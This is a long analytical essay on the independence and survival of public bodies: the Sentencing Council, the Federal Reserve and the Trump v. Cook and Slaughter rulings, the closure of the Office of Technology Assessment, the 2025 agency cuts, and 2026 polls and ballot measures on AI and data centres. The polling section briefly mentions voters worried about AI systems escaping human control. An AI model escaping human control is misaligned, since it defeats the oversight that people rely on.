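The consent rule seems to have caused little trouble so far. The Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice agreed that the Sentencing Council could go on making minor changes as before, according to its *Imposition of community and custodial guideline*, a consultation that opened in June 2026. The Sentencing Council's *Updates* (2026) records a new hare coursing guideline on 14 May, presumably with their consent. In a notice on changes made in early October, the Sentencing Council (2026) said it was still waiting for consent to publish guidance on three new requirements that courts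 could already attach to community and suspended sentences. Until consent is given, the guideline only tells courts that the requirements exist. The consultation closed on 2 September, so the wait may be an ordinary delay.

Neither of them appears to have refused a guideline, and a refusal would be hard to hide because the law requires published reasons. Earlier influence would be much harder to detect. Members may never make a proposal they expect the Lord Chancellor to refuse, and a Lord Chancellor who dislikes a subject can try to keep it out of the business plan.

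## The Federal Reserve: highly visible and still protected

The Sentencing Council worked quietly for fifteen years, then lost a guideline and the final say over future ones within about a year of making the news. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has had far more attention for much longer. Its interest-rate decisions change what people pay for a mortgage and sometimes put them out of work, and since 2025 a president has openly tried to make it do what he wants. Yet in September 2026 it raised rates when he wanted them lower, which suggests that visible and painful decisions don't always end an agency's independence.

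### How the Fed is insulated

Congress created the Fed in 1913 and restructured it in 1933 and 1935. Seven governors run it from Washington. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them to staggered 14-year terms. One seat should come free every two years, so a president can normally expect to fill two in a four-year term. In practice, governors often leave early. Lisa Cook, the governor at the centre of the current dispute, joined in 2022 to finish the last two years of another governor's term, and the Senate confirmed her the next year to a full term ending in 2038.

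The president can remove a governor only "for cause", which the law does not define. The FTC's statute, by contrast, lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal.

Governors also share their most important power, setting interest rates, with the regional Reserve Banks, which local commercial banks own. The Federal Open Market Committee sets rates, and its twelve voters are the seven governors and five regional bank presidents. The White House appoints none of those five. A U.S. president who had chosen four governors would have a majority on the board but only a third of the votes on rates. But the board approves the choice of regional presidents, so control of the board could eventually bring control of the committee.

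The Fed sets its own budget and funds itself, mainly from interest on the government bonds it holds. In 2023 it lost more than $100 billion because it paid banks more interest than it earned. It kept operating without asking Congress for money, whereas most agencies would first have had to explain themselves to a budget committee.

### Inflation on the front page

For long periods most voters could ignore the Fed, but that changed when prices began to climb in 2021. Fed officials at first wrongly expected the rise to pass by itself, and they kept the Fed's main interest rate near zero until March 2022. By that June consumer prices were about 9 per cent higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise in four decades, while the Fed's target was 2 per cent. By July 2023 the Fed had raised its rate above 5 per cent, and the typical new mortgage cost more than twice as much in interest as it had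 two years before.

The Fed had failed to control inflation, its best-known job, and then hurt borrowers to bring it down. Republicans blamed it for letting inflation start, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, told its chair, Jerome Powell, that his rate rises could put two million people out of work. Congress nevertheless left the Fed's legal protection alone. President Biden, whose party was suffering in the polls because of inflation, wrote in May 2022 that he would not try to influence the Fed's decisions. No law required that promise, which is a good example of the convention Vermeule describes, under which politicians expect interference to hurt them politically.

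High salience alone did the Fed little institutional harm between 2021 and 2024. The serious threat came later, after inflation had fallen a long way, from a president who did not feel bound by the convention of respecting the Fed's independence.

### Pressure on the chair, then on a governor

President Trump chose Powell as chair in his first term. In his second, he demanded lower interest rates, insulted Powell repeatedly, and wrote in April 2025 that Powell's "termination cannot come fast enough". In January 2026 Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony to Congress about renovating its headquarters. He called the subpoenas a pretext for punishing the Fed over interest rates. Powell remained chair until his term as chair ended in May, and Trump replaced him with Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor.

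The attack on Cook went further, since no president had ever tried to fire a governor. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes the events. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the big mortgage companies, posted a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter.

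Cook denied the charge and sued. On 9 September a district court ordered the Fed to keep her in her post while the case continued, and the Supreme Court left that order in place on 29 June 2026. But the justices did not decide whether she had done anything wrong, and the mortgage documents were not in the record. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted the same day that the ruling left the president free to try again.

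After the ruling, the White House told Lisa Cook that Trump was again considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In early October he set up a committee to investigate her, and PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) quotes his memo as saying that she "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November. The committee's three members all owe their positions to Trump, who had already tried to fire Cook: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he chose to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labor secretary.

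The timing suggests that interest rates mattered more than the mortgage allegations. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that the Fed had raised rates in September, under Warsh, and that Cook has always voted with the majority. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore, thought Trump believed a hostile board had constrained Warsh, his own choice as chair. If so, Trump had learned that replacing the chair achieves little when the chair has only one of twelve votes.

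Cook's lawyers at first said she welcomed the chance to clear her name. By 17 November, with the hearing now due in December, she was refusing to take part. *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes her lawyers calling the panel "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The White House has threatened to go ahead without her and to count her absence against her. The district court case is still open, so a second dismissal would probably go straight back to a judge. Asked in October whether he or the Fed would be involved in the hearing, Warsh replied, "not to my knowledge".

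Cook remains a governor, and the Fed remains free to raise rates against the president's wishes. It is much harder to tell whether the pressure has changed anyone's vote. The Fed cut rates three times in late 2025, which Trump wanted, but the job market was weakening and many economists favoured cuts anyway. Chief Justice John Roberts raised this concern in *Cook*, writing that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, the thought would weigh on a governor deciding "what to say and how to vote".

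### Two rulings on one day

American independent agencies had relied since 1935 on the Supreme Court's decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, without citing any of the causes listed in the statute. The Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC worked partly like a court and partly like a legislature, so it did not use the president's executive power and its members did not have to answer to him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts at first applied this reasoning broadly to boards with several members.

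In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Roberts rejected that picture of the FTC, which enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, sues companies and collects billions of dollars in penalties. He concluded that this work is executing the law, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss those who use it for him. Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to create agencies free from presidential control. Roberts called that "precisely the problem" and added that freedom from the president often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress, which is close to Lewis's explanation of why insulated agencies lasted.

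*Trump v. Cook* came out the same day, also written by Roberts, and went the other way:

| | *Trump v. Slaughter* | *Trump v. Cook* |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–3 | 5–4 |
| Official | FTC commissioner, seven-year term | Fed governor, 14-year term |
| Reason for dismissal | The administration's priorities | Alleged false statements about mortgages |
| Government's argument | The protection is unconstitutional | The president had a good enough cause |
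| Result | Presidents can dismiss commissioners at will | Cook stays while her case continues |
| Left open | The Fed and some specialist courts | What counts as cause, and whether Cook's conduct does |

The government had not challenged the Fed's protection itself. It argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's integrity was sufficient cause, and that a court could not in any case order that Cook remain in office during the lawsuit. The majority rejected all three arguments, as well as Cook's view that only misconduct in office or ineligibility could count as cause. It set a standard between the two positions, a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged conduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A president may not use a pretext to obtain a "more congenial" replacement.

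The ruling itself rested on the narrower ground that an official with a fixed term and protection from removal must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and a post on social media provided neither. The hearing can be brief and entirely on paper. Roberts mentioned in passing that President Taft had once convened a "committee of inquiry" before dismissing two officials, and the White House has since given its panel for Cook the same name. The procedure protects Cook from a hasty dismissal, but a president who follows it carefully may still be able to remove her.

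The majority then went beyond what the parties had asked and held that the Fed's protection was constitutional. Roberts relied on history, placing the Fed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which also managed the currency without presidential control. He argued that the founders had seen the harm that even a suspicion of political influence over money could do.

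Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, objecting that the two decisions were in "serious tension". Under *Slaughter*, any agency that carries out a law against private parties uses executive power and must answer to the president. The Fed does this too, since it writes rules for banks and can punish those that break them. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She also asked whether all the Fed's present powers are close enough to monetary policy, and whether other agencies might have histories that justify an exception, but Roberts answered little of her argument.

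The comparison with the early banks is also loose. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, whereas the president nominates every Fed governor. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks, unlike the Fed, had no regulatory role. The majority disagreed, citing work that describes the early banks as a "watchdog over state banks".

Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities, so only two of the nine justices fully supported both the general rule and the exception for the Fed. The Fed is safer than that count suggests, because only Thomas argued that its protection was unconstitutional. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch mainly objected that the Court had decided too much too soon, and Barrett left the question open. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* calls the Fed the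 only exception to the *Slaughter* rule so far.

### Why the Fed has held out so far

The usual explanation is that investors punish interference at once. If they expect a central bank under political control to tolerate inflation, they demand higher interest on long-term loans, so a president who attacks the Fed to make borrowing cheaper can make it more expensive. Something like this happened in April 2025, when share prices, the dollar and long-term government bonds all fell after Trump renewed his attacks on Powell. The next day he said he had no intention of firing Powell, and markets recovered. Worries about tariffs were also moving prices that month, so the attack on Powell may not account for all of the fall.

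Markets were much calmer when he dismissed Cook that August. Perhaps investors thought one governor mattered less than the chair, or they trusted the courts to keep her in post. If they trusted the courts, the legal and market protections partly replace each other, because investors react less when the Fed looks legally secure, and an attack then does the president less harm.

A leader may also interfere with a central bank despite the market reaction. In March 2021 President Erdoğan dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, Naci Ağbal, two days after a large rate rise. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when trading opened, but Erdoğan did not reinstate him. Market losses can discourage interference only if somebody cares about them.

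In the United States, Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could bring "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies", and he gave this as a reason to settle the constitutional question at once. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited a brief from former Treasury secretaries that made a similar point. Investors therefore helped the Fed in court as well as in the White House, without having to sell anything. The FTC could not make a comparable argument, because no one expected a financial panic if the president controlled competition policy.

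Congress has also helped protect the Fed, mostly by refusing to cooperate with the president. After the subpoenas to the Fed, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican on the committee that handles Fed nominations, said he would oppose any nominee until the matter was resolved. A president who removes a governor needs the Senate to confirm a successor, so even a few senators from his own party can reduce what he gains from the removal. Congress has not strengthened the law, though the Congressional Research Service points out that it could define "cause" or specify how a hearing must work. Congress could also abolish the protection.

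The fate of the Second Bank shows that a central bank is safer when its opponents, rather than its supporters, need a new law. The bank's charter had an expiry date. In 1832 Congress passed a bill to extend it, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, accusing the bank of making "the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He won re-election easily, and the charter lapsed. Roberts wrote that the bank's independence "was to prove its downfall". This famous, independent bank fell to much the sort of populist attack that Culpepper describes, although most of Congress supported it. Today's Fed has no expiry date, so a hostile president would need a new law to abolish it, and the same degree of support in Congress would be enough to save it.

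A measurable goal is a more doubtful protection. Anyone can compare inflation with the 2 per cent target every month, which makes it hard for the Fed to hide a failure or for critics to invent one. Inflation was plainly too high in 2022, and the Fed's critics used that against it. But the same measure helped the Fed recover, because inflation had fallen to about 3 per cent by mid-2023 and no committee had to certify the improvement. The Atomic Energy Commission never had a comparable figure that could end the argument over emergency cooling.

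The Fed's legal mandate is less clear-cut than its inflation target. Congress told it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", goals that can conflict. A president who wants cheaper loans can therefore claim to be defending the mandate too. The target defines when prices are rising too fast, but not how many lost jobs or how large an increase in mortgage costs is acceptable to slow them.

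Legal history did the most to keep Cook in office, and it protected the Fed almost by accident. Congress wrote "for cause" into a statute, but no president had tested the words before 2025, so nobody knew what they required. The Fed's reputation and the fear of a crisis gave judges reasons to read them as strong protection. The Fed's prominence may have helped it in the end. The justices deliberated for months over an institution everyone agreed was important, but they let the president keep several other dismissed officials out of office during their lawsuits. This suggests that attention harms an insulated agency mainly when few powerful people would lose from its defeat, and many would lose from the Fed's.

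### Saying less about awkward subjects

The Fed cannot avoid attention, but a central bank can influence what the attention is about. *Noisy politics, quiet technocrats* (2025) tests this across 18 central banks, using more than 11,000 speeches. It examines how institutions designed for quiet politics respond to the greater public attention economic policy has received since the 2008 financial crisis.

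The study focuses on *quantitative easing*, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds, and sometimes other assets, to lower long-term interest rates. Critics say this pushes up house prices, moves exchange rates, favours large companies that borrow by selling bonds, and supports polluting firms if the bank buys their debt. The hypothesis was that a central bank with an active programme would discuss these side effects less often in public, because each mention invites an attack.

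The study uses a panel regression, which compares many central banks over time, to estimate how their speeches differ when an asset-purchase programme is running. As a group, banks that were buying assets spoke less about house prices, exchange rates and climate change, but not less about corporate debt. The study also predicted differences between countries based on what each bank bought and what its economy relied on, such as exports or domestic spending. The results supported three of these four predictions.

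Central banks tend to buy bonds when the economy is weak, and officials may then have more urgent things to discuss than climate change. That could explain some of the silence, but it explains the silence on house prices less well, because cheaper mortgages are one of the main ways bond-buying is supposed to help. The study is fairly good evidence that officials avoid contentious subjects, though it does not show that avoiding them makes a central bank safer.

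This silence differs from the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy because the purchases are public and anyone can ask what they do to house prices. The harm is less obvious, but central banks say they believe in openness, and a homebuyer who suspects that the central bank has raised prices will not find silence reassuring. A policy that officials never defend in public may also have few defenders when a politician attacks it.

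### What another body could copy

Congress can still write long, staggered terms into a statute, but they now achieve little at most American agencies. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts explained that without removal protection, a term only caps an official's time in office and guarantees no minimum. *Slaughter* rules out that protection for any new body that enforces the law against companies, which would probably include an AI regulator. Countries whose courts have no such rule can copy both the Fed's terms and its removal protection.

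Independent funding is easier to copy, but it works badly alone, because a president who can replace an agency's head can choose one who declines the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Fed without an annual vote in Congress. But the Supreme Court struck down its director's removal protection in 2020, as the law firm Paul Weiss recounts. In February 2025 the acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Fed that the bureau would not take its next instalment.

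A legislature could also give some votes to people whom politicians do not appoint, like the Fed's regional presidents. This arrangement has protected interest-rate decisions from a change of chair, and countries with a different constitution could do the same without a history like the Fed's. In the United States it would be risky, because the Supreme Court accepted the Fed's unusual structure partly because of its history. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges might look for similar founding-era precedents when they consider other officials' protection, and few modern subjects of regulation have one.

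Other bodies could adopt a numerical goal where specialists agree on what to measure and the public can check the results, but these conditions are hard to meet. Goals that depend on the regulator's own assessments would not help much, because critics who distrust the regulator would also distrust its numbers.

Protection by financial markets is the hardest kind to arrange on purpose. Greasley and Hanretty found that British regulators closed less often than other bodies, which suggests that investors can help protect agencies much smaller than a central bank, at least where companies have put money into pipes or power stations relying on a promise. But most regulators could lose their independence without any immediate change in market prices, and some regulated firms would even gain.

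The Court has also made it risky to put a new function inside the Fed to share its protection. Roberts warned that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, a law firm's summary, treats this as a ban, which goes a little further than his words. Still, moving an unrelated regulator into the Fed would invite a lawsuit and could bring the Fed's own exception before the judges again.

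## Closed while few were watching: the Office of Technology Assessment and the small agencies of 2025

The Federal Reserve has kept its independence partly because so many people would lose if a president took control of it. Almost nobody stood to lose in that way when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its scientific advisory body, in 1995 to save about $20 million a year. The OTA's work was technical, and few voters had heard of it. In 2025 President Trump tried to shrink seven small federal bodies to almost nothing with a single order. Most of these bodies had a low profile, but it did not keep them safe.

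### Advice for committees

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains that presidents had their own scientific advisers, while legislators often had to judge a programme by questioning the scientists who wanted money for it. Congress created OTA in 1972 to give it early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Over the next 23 years the office produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects such as energy, health care and missile defence. They set out options without recommending any, so that members of either party could use the reports.

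Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment a bipartisan board to protect it. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies and appointed its director for up to six years. The chair alternated between the chambers with each new Congress. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. The majority party could not easily turn the office against the minority, and both parties would share the blame for a bad report.

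However, committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House for OTA's entire working life until 1995. Republicans could therefore suspect that they were paying for the Democrats' research, however evenly the board was split. The board also had no money of its own, and Congress voted on OTA's budget every year. The budget rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, but after inflation it had peaked in 1992. Congress also capped the permanent staff, at 143 from 1985 onwards, though the office used many outside contractors.

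OTA had some determined enemies. In the 1980s it published a study that doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, although it praised the office's quality controls in the same paper. Three outside analysts reviewed the study for OTA's director and commended it, but Heritage thought they were unsympathetic to missile defence too. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Few voters probably followed this quarrel, but some Republicans in Congress remembered it.

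### A saving of $20 million

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after campaigning for smaller government under the Contract with America. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, their leaders soon announced that they intended to eliminate the office. The federal government spent about $1.5 trillion in 1995, and closing OTA would save roughly one dollar in every 70,000. The closure was more valuable as a gesture, because OTA was funded from Congress's own budget and the new majority could show that it was willing to cut its own services. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that budget, called the closure "legislative rightsizing".

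Packard conceded that OTA had "done a good job" and employed "good, solid professionals", but argued that other agencies could do the same work. His argument fits poorly with Carpenter and Lewis's model, in which politicians close an agency once they have seen enough evidence of failure. Critics had a real complaint that OTA was slow, since a report could take 18 months or more and sometimes arrived after Congress had made up its mind. But slowness would normally be a reason to reform an office, and Packard wanted to abolish OTA.

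Some Republicans tried to save the work. Amo Houghton, supported by Henry Hyde, proposed moving most of OTA into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that this amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate committee report saying the House had adopted a transfer. Congress gave the office only $3.6 million for the next year, to pay for closing it. The House never formally appointed its half of the board that year, so the senators served alone until the end. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

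Congress could close OTA with little political risk because nearly all of its users worked in the Capitol. The office regulated no one, so it made no rulings that an industry could rely on or a campaign group could want enforced. It gave out no grants, and probably few of the outside researchers it hired depended on it for a living. A committee aide who missed its reports could not threaten a member with the loss of votes. Voters could not see what they had lost, because nobody can identify a bad law that a missing report would have prevented.

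Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so the office still exists on paper, as the Medicare payment board did before its repeal. The House voted $6 million to revive OTA in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. After closing OTA, Congress had found that it still wanted some of the work, and by 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had been doing technology assessments at its request for years. That year GAO announced plans to expand a new science office to 140 analysts, almost exactly OTA's old staff limit.

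### Seven bodies on one list

On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered seven bodies to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut the rest to "the minimum presence and function required by law". The text, the Federal Register's *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), names:

- the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps unions and employers settle disputes
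- the Institute of Museum and Library Services, which gives grants to libraries and museums
- the Minority Business Development Agency, which helps businesses owned by members of minorities
- the Interagency Council on Homelessness, which coordinates federal policy on homelessness
- the Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and other broadcasters
- the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a foreign-policy research centre
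- the Community Development Financial Institutions Fund, which supports lenders in poor areas

The order's only stated reason is that the president had found these bodies "unnecessary". Each had seven days to tell the White House budget office which of its functions the law required. Congress had not asked for the order. The day after signing it, Trump signed a budget act that kept funding for the first three bodies on this list at the previous year's level, about $417 million in total.

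The first three agencies emptied within weeks. In a later ruling against the government, a federal judge in Rhode Island described how this happened (McConnell (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*). Leaders of the library institute told employees to expect the agency to be stripped "down to the studs". They put all 77 staff on leave, then recalled 12, only one of whom had worked on the institute's main grant programme for states. They also cancelled well over 1,000 grants with the same form letter.

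| Body | What it lost in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Library institute | 65 of 77 staff on leave; over 1,000 grants | Operating under a settlement; funding for 2027 not settled |
| Minority business agency | All 49 staff on leave or moved elsewhere; its existing grants | Won in court in November 2025; the government appealed |
| Mediation service | All but 10 to 15 of more than 200 staff | Operating, with new limits on arbitration; same appeal |
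| Homelessness council | Its staff, its office lease and all the work its statute requires | Won in court in November 2025; same appeal |

### What the courts restored

On 4 April 2025, 21 state attorneys general sued over the first three bodies in the table, and they later added the homelessness council. The government argued that disputes over cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims and those over dismissed staff belonged with federal employment boards. That would have split the case into many small claims, none of them about whether a president may shut an agency that Congress created. The judge held that the states were challenging the overall decision to dismantle the agencies, which an ordinary court could review.

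McConnell's order of 13 May required the administration to stop the closures and bring back the staff (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Even so, the Commerce Department sent layoff notices to 24 employees of the minority business agency in October, during a government shutdown. It withdrew them after Congress passed a budget act that cancelled layoffs made during the shutdown. On 21 November, in a second *Memorandum and Order*, McConnell (2025) ruled that the administration had acted unlawfully at all four bodies, because Congress had created and continued to fund them.

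The library institute recovered the most. It restored its grants in December and accepted new applications in January, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). The government appealed that month, but the institute dropped out of the appeal on 6 April, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Gutting IMLS and Other Small Agencies*. Three days later the government settled a separate lawsuit by the American Library Association and a public employees' union. Under the settlement, described in AP's *Plaintiffs settle with Trump administration* (2026), the institute withdrew its 2025 layoffs and promised not to lay off anyone else to carry out the order.

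The appeal over the other three was still open in the summer of 2026. In September, appeals court judges who seem to have been hearing this case suggested that the administration had avoided issuing written guidance to keep courts from reviewing its closures (Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*).

The states' lawsuit did not cover the Agency for Global Media, the Wilson Center or the community lending fund, so its rulings did not protect them. Government Executive (2025) noted that another judge had already ruled against closing the media agency, whose broadcaster Voice of America had put nearly all its staff on leave within days of the order.

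Some bodies that reopened have changed. The mediation service traditionally sent a list of arbitrators to any union that asked for one. A new policy lets it investigate whether a dispute qualifies for arbitration if a government agency objects to taking part. Unions say that this exceeds its legal powers (Wagner (2026), *Unions accuse mediation agency of ‘doublespeak’ in updated lawsuit*). Law360's *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions* describes four unions asking a judge to overturn what appear to be the same limits. In February 2026 the Institute of Museum and Library Services (2026) announced $4.2 million for AI projects and stressed that they advanced the president's AI plan. The sum is less than 2 per cent of its annual budget, but the institute narrowly escaped closure and has good reason to please the people who tried to close it.

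### Where defenders come from

Unlike OTA, the institute had a constituency outside Washington, because libraries lost money when it stopped working. It sends states about $180 million a year for their libraries. When its staff disappeared, libraries cut their opening hours, and small and rural ones suffered most, according to Straight Arrow News' *Librarians, union settle with Trump administration over federal IMLS cuts*. The American Library Association (2026) sued the government and publicised the damage.

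These losses also mattered legally, because a plaintiff in an American court must show harm. The states could do so because they had lost grants and mediators. An agency's clients can therefore defend it in court as well as at elections. When an agency's benefits are spread thinly over the whole population, fewer people can show that its closure harmed them.

A lawsuit by OTA's clients could not have saved it, because Congress ended its funding lawfully. The courts stopped a president from closing agencies without Congress, but they would not have prevented Congress from doing so. The library institute still faces that risk. The library association says that the White House budget for 2027 "zeroes out" the institute's funding, while a House committee has voted to keep it at its current level. American Libraries' *What the Election Results Mean for Libraries* (2026) warns that the current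 temporary budget expires on 11 December. Susan Collins, the Republican senator who chairs the appropriations committee and has long supported library funding, lost her seat in November, although the association expects the new Congress to be friendlier overall.

These cases show that low salience gives an agency only limited protection. A politician gains few votes by attacking an agency few people have heard of, but he also meets little resistance if he wants to close it for some other reason, such as an old grudge or a promise to cut government. Obscurity therefore protects an agency only while nobody in power wants to close it, and the agency has little control over that.

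Obscure bodies are also easier to attack in groups. Overriding one small office may not be worth a politician's time, but a list of seven makes a headline about cutting bureaucracy and takes little more work. OTA's closure was likewise one item in a larger programme of cuts. Grouping served a different purpose in the base closures, where a single package helped Congress accept losses that it would have blocked one at a time.

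### Small, unprotected or obscure?

Defenders of the original claim can reply that Trump chose these bodies because they were small and weakly protected, and that their obscurity was incidental. None had a head with the legal protection of a Fed governor, and the minority business agency and the lending fund are parts of ordinary government departments. An agency with 49 employees is also easy to empty. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of Lewis's 2002 study, reports that smaller agencies were more likely to disappear. On this view, the 2025 order is weak evidence about insulated agencies, because these bodies were hardly insulated.

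This is a fair objection, and it is hard to test because small agencies are usually obscure too. The claim that the seven were obscure also rests on inference from their size and work. Counts of news stories or polls from before March 2025 would be better evidence. "Obscure" is probably a poor description of some of the seven. Voice of America has a large audience abroad, and many Americans use a library that the institute supports, even if they have never heard of it.

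Small size and weak protection explain how quickly the administration could empty these bodies better than they explain why it wanted to. It also set out to dismantle the Department of Education, which is large and famous, and dismissed commissioners at the FTC and the NRC, who had legal protection on paper. The library institute had about half as many staff as OTA, and its head had no special protection, whereas OTA had a bipartisan board. But unlike OTA, the institute had grant recipients in every state, and it reopened. The comparison is imperfect because a president attacked the institute, while Congress closed OTA. If Congress adopts the White House's proposal to stop funding the institute, its clients will have to win votes in Congress instead of lawsuits.

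## How much attention voters pay to AI

In 2026 polls, the share of American voters who treated AI as important ranged from 1 to 56 per cent, depending on the question. A regulator could do nearly all its work unnoticed if the low figure is the better guide, but the high figure would mean that most voters already care about its subject. Obscurity alone would not keep it safe, since Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment although few voters had heard of it.

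### Why the polls disagree

Voters are least likely to name AI as a priority when a question allows only one answer. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. One per cent chose AI, and 3 per cent made it their second choice. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) asked registered voters in July to say in their own words what one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. AI was not among the six topics that at least 4 per cent of them named.

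Many more people say AI is important when they rate issues one at a time. Pew Research Center (2026), which also published the July survey, asked registered voters to rate 16 issues before the November election. AI came eleventh, with 44 per cent calling it very important to their vote.

The exit poll, which asked about AI and data centres together, produced the highest figure. NBC reported that 56 per cent of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half. The NBC and CBS figures may not be independent, since one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*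 (2026).

Energy is a useful comparison because agencies that Congress set up to be independent, such as the NRC, already regulate much of it. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) includes energy in a single-answer question, and CBS News (2026) reports exit-poll results for the cost of living.

| Question | AI | Energy | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one issue is the biggest facing the country? | 1% | – | Cost of living, 29% |
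| Which one issue matters most to your vote? | – | 1% | Economy, 48% |
| Which one issue should candidates talk about? (own words) | Under 4% | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Is this issue very important to your vote? | 44% | 54% | Economy, 84% |
| Was this a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56%, with data centres | – | Cost of living and corruption, about 90% each |

Poll questions that let people choose only one issue measure priority, which is close to Culpepper's definition of salience as importance relative to other issues. Very few voters choose AI. But in Puck's poll only 2 per cent chose abortion and 1 per cent gun rights, though abortion is a prominent issue in American politics. In Pew's ratings, abortion, gun policy and AI are within two points of each other. Answers to a single-choice question therefore don't show whether people ignore an issue or many care about it but rank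 it below the price of food.

Ratings have the opposite weakness, because respondents can call every issue important. The 56 per cent for AI and data centres looks less impressive beside the 90 per cent for corruption. Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about her electricity bill also counted the same as one worried about AI systems escaping human control.

AI came near the bottom when Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Six per cent picked AI or data centres, compared with 14 per cent for energy and 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. If Culpepper is right that voters influence a government only when it believes they are watching, the staff's expectations may matter as much as what voters tell pollsters.

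### Data centres on the ballot

Voters had much stronger views about data centres near their homes. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which voted against requiring public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers count a few more measures.

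Many of these measures were narrower than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists at least six places that voted for outright bans, although its headline describes all ten states as having done so. Other places capped the electricity a data centre could draw, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for periods such as 180 days.

Some of the votes overturned the kind of decision that officials normally make with little public attention. Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November about 80 per cent of voters rejected each of the four changes.

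Officials in Piqua, also in Ohio, fared worse. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that the city's commissioners approved a data centre for Facebook's owner, Meta, in November 2025. A year later, voters banned data centres from the city by two to one and recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor. The recall punished particular officials for a single approval, though they were ordinary politicians rather than members of an insulated body.

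Voters also took some decisions out of officials' hands. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 66 per cent to 34 to require public approval before the city creates large tax-incentive districts. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Legislators delegate to independent agencies because they think voters' short-term wishes would lead to bad decisions, but these voters took decisions back because they distrusted their officials' judgement.

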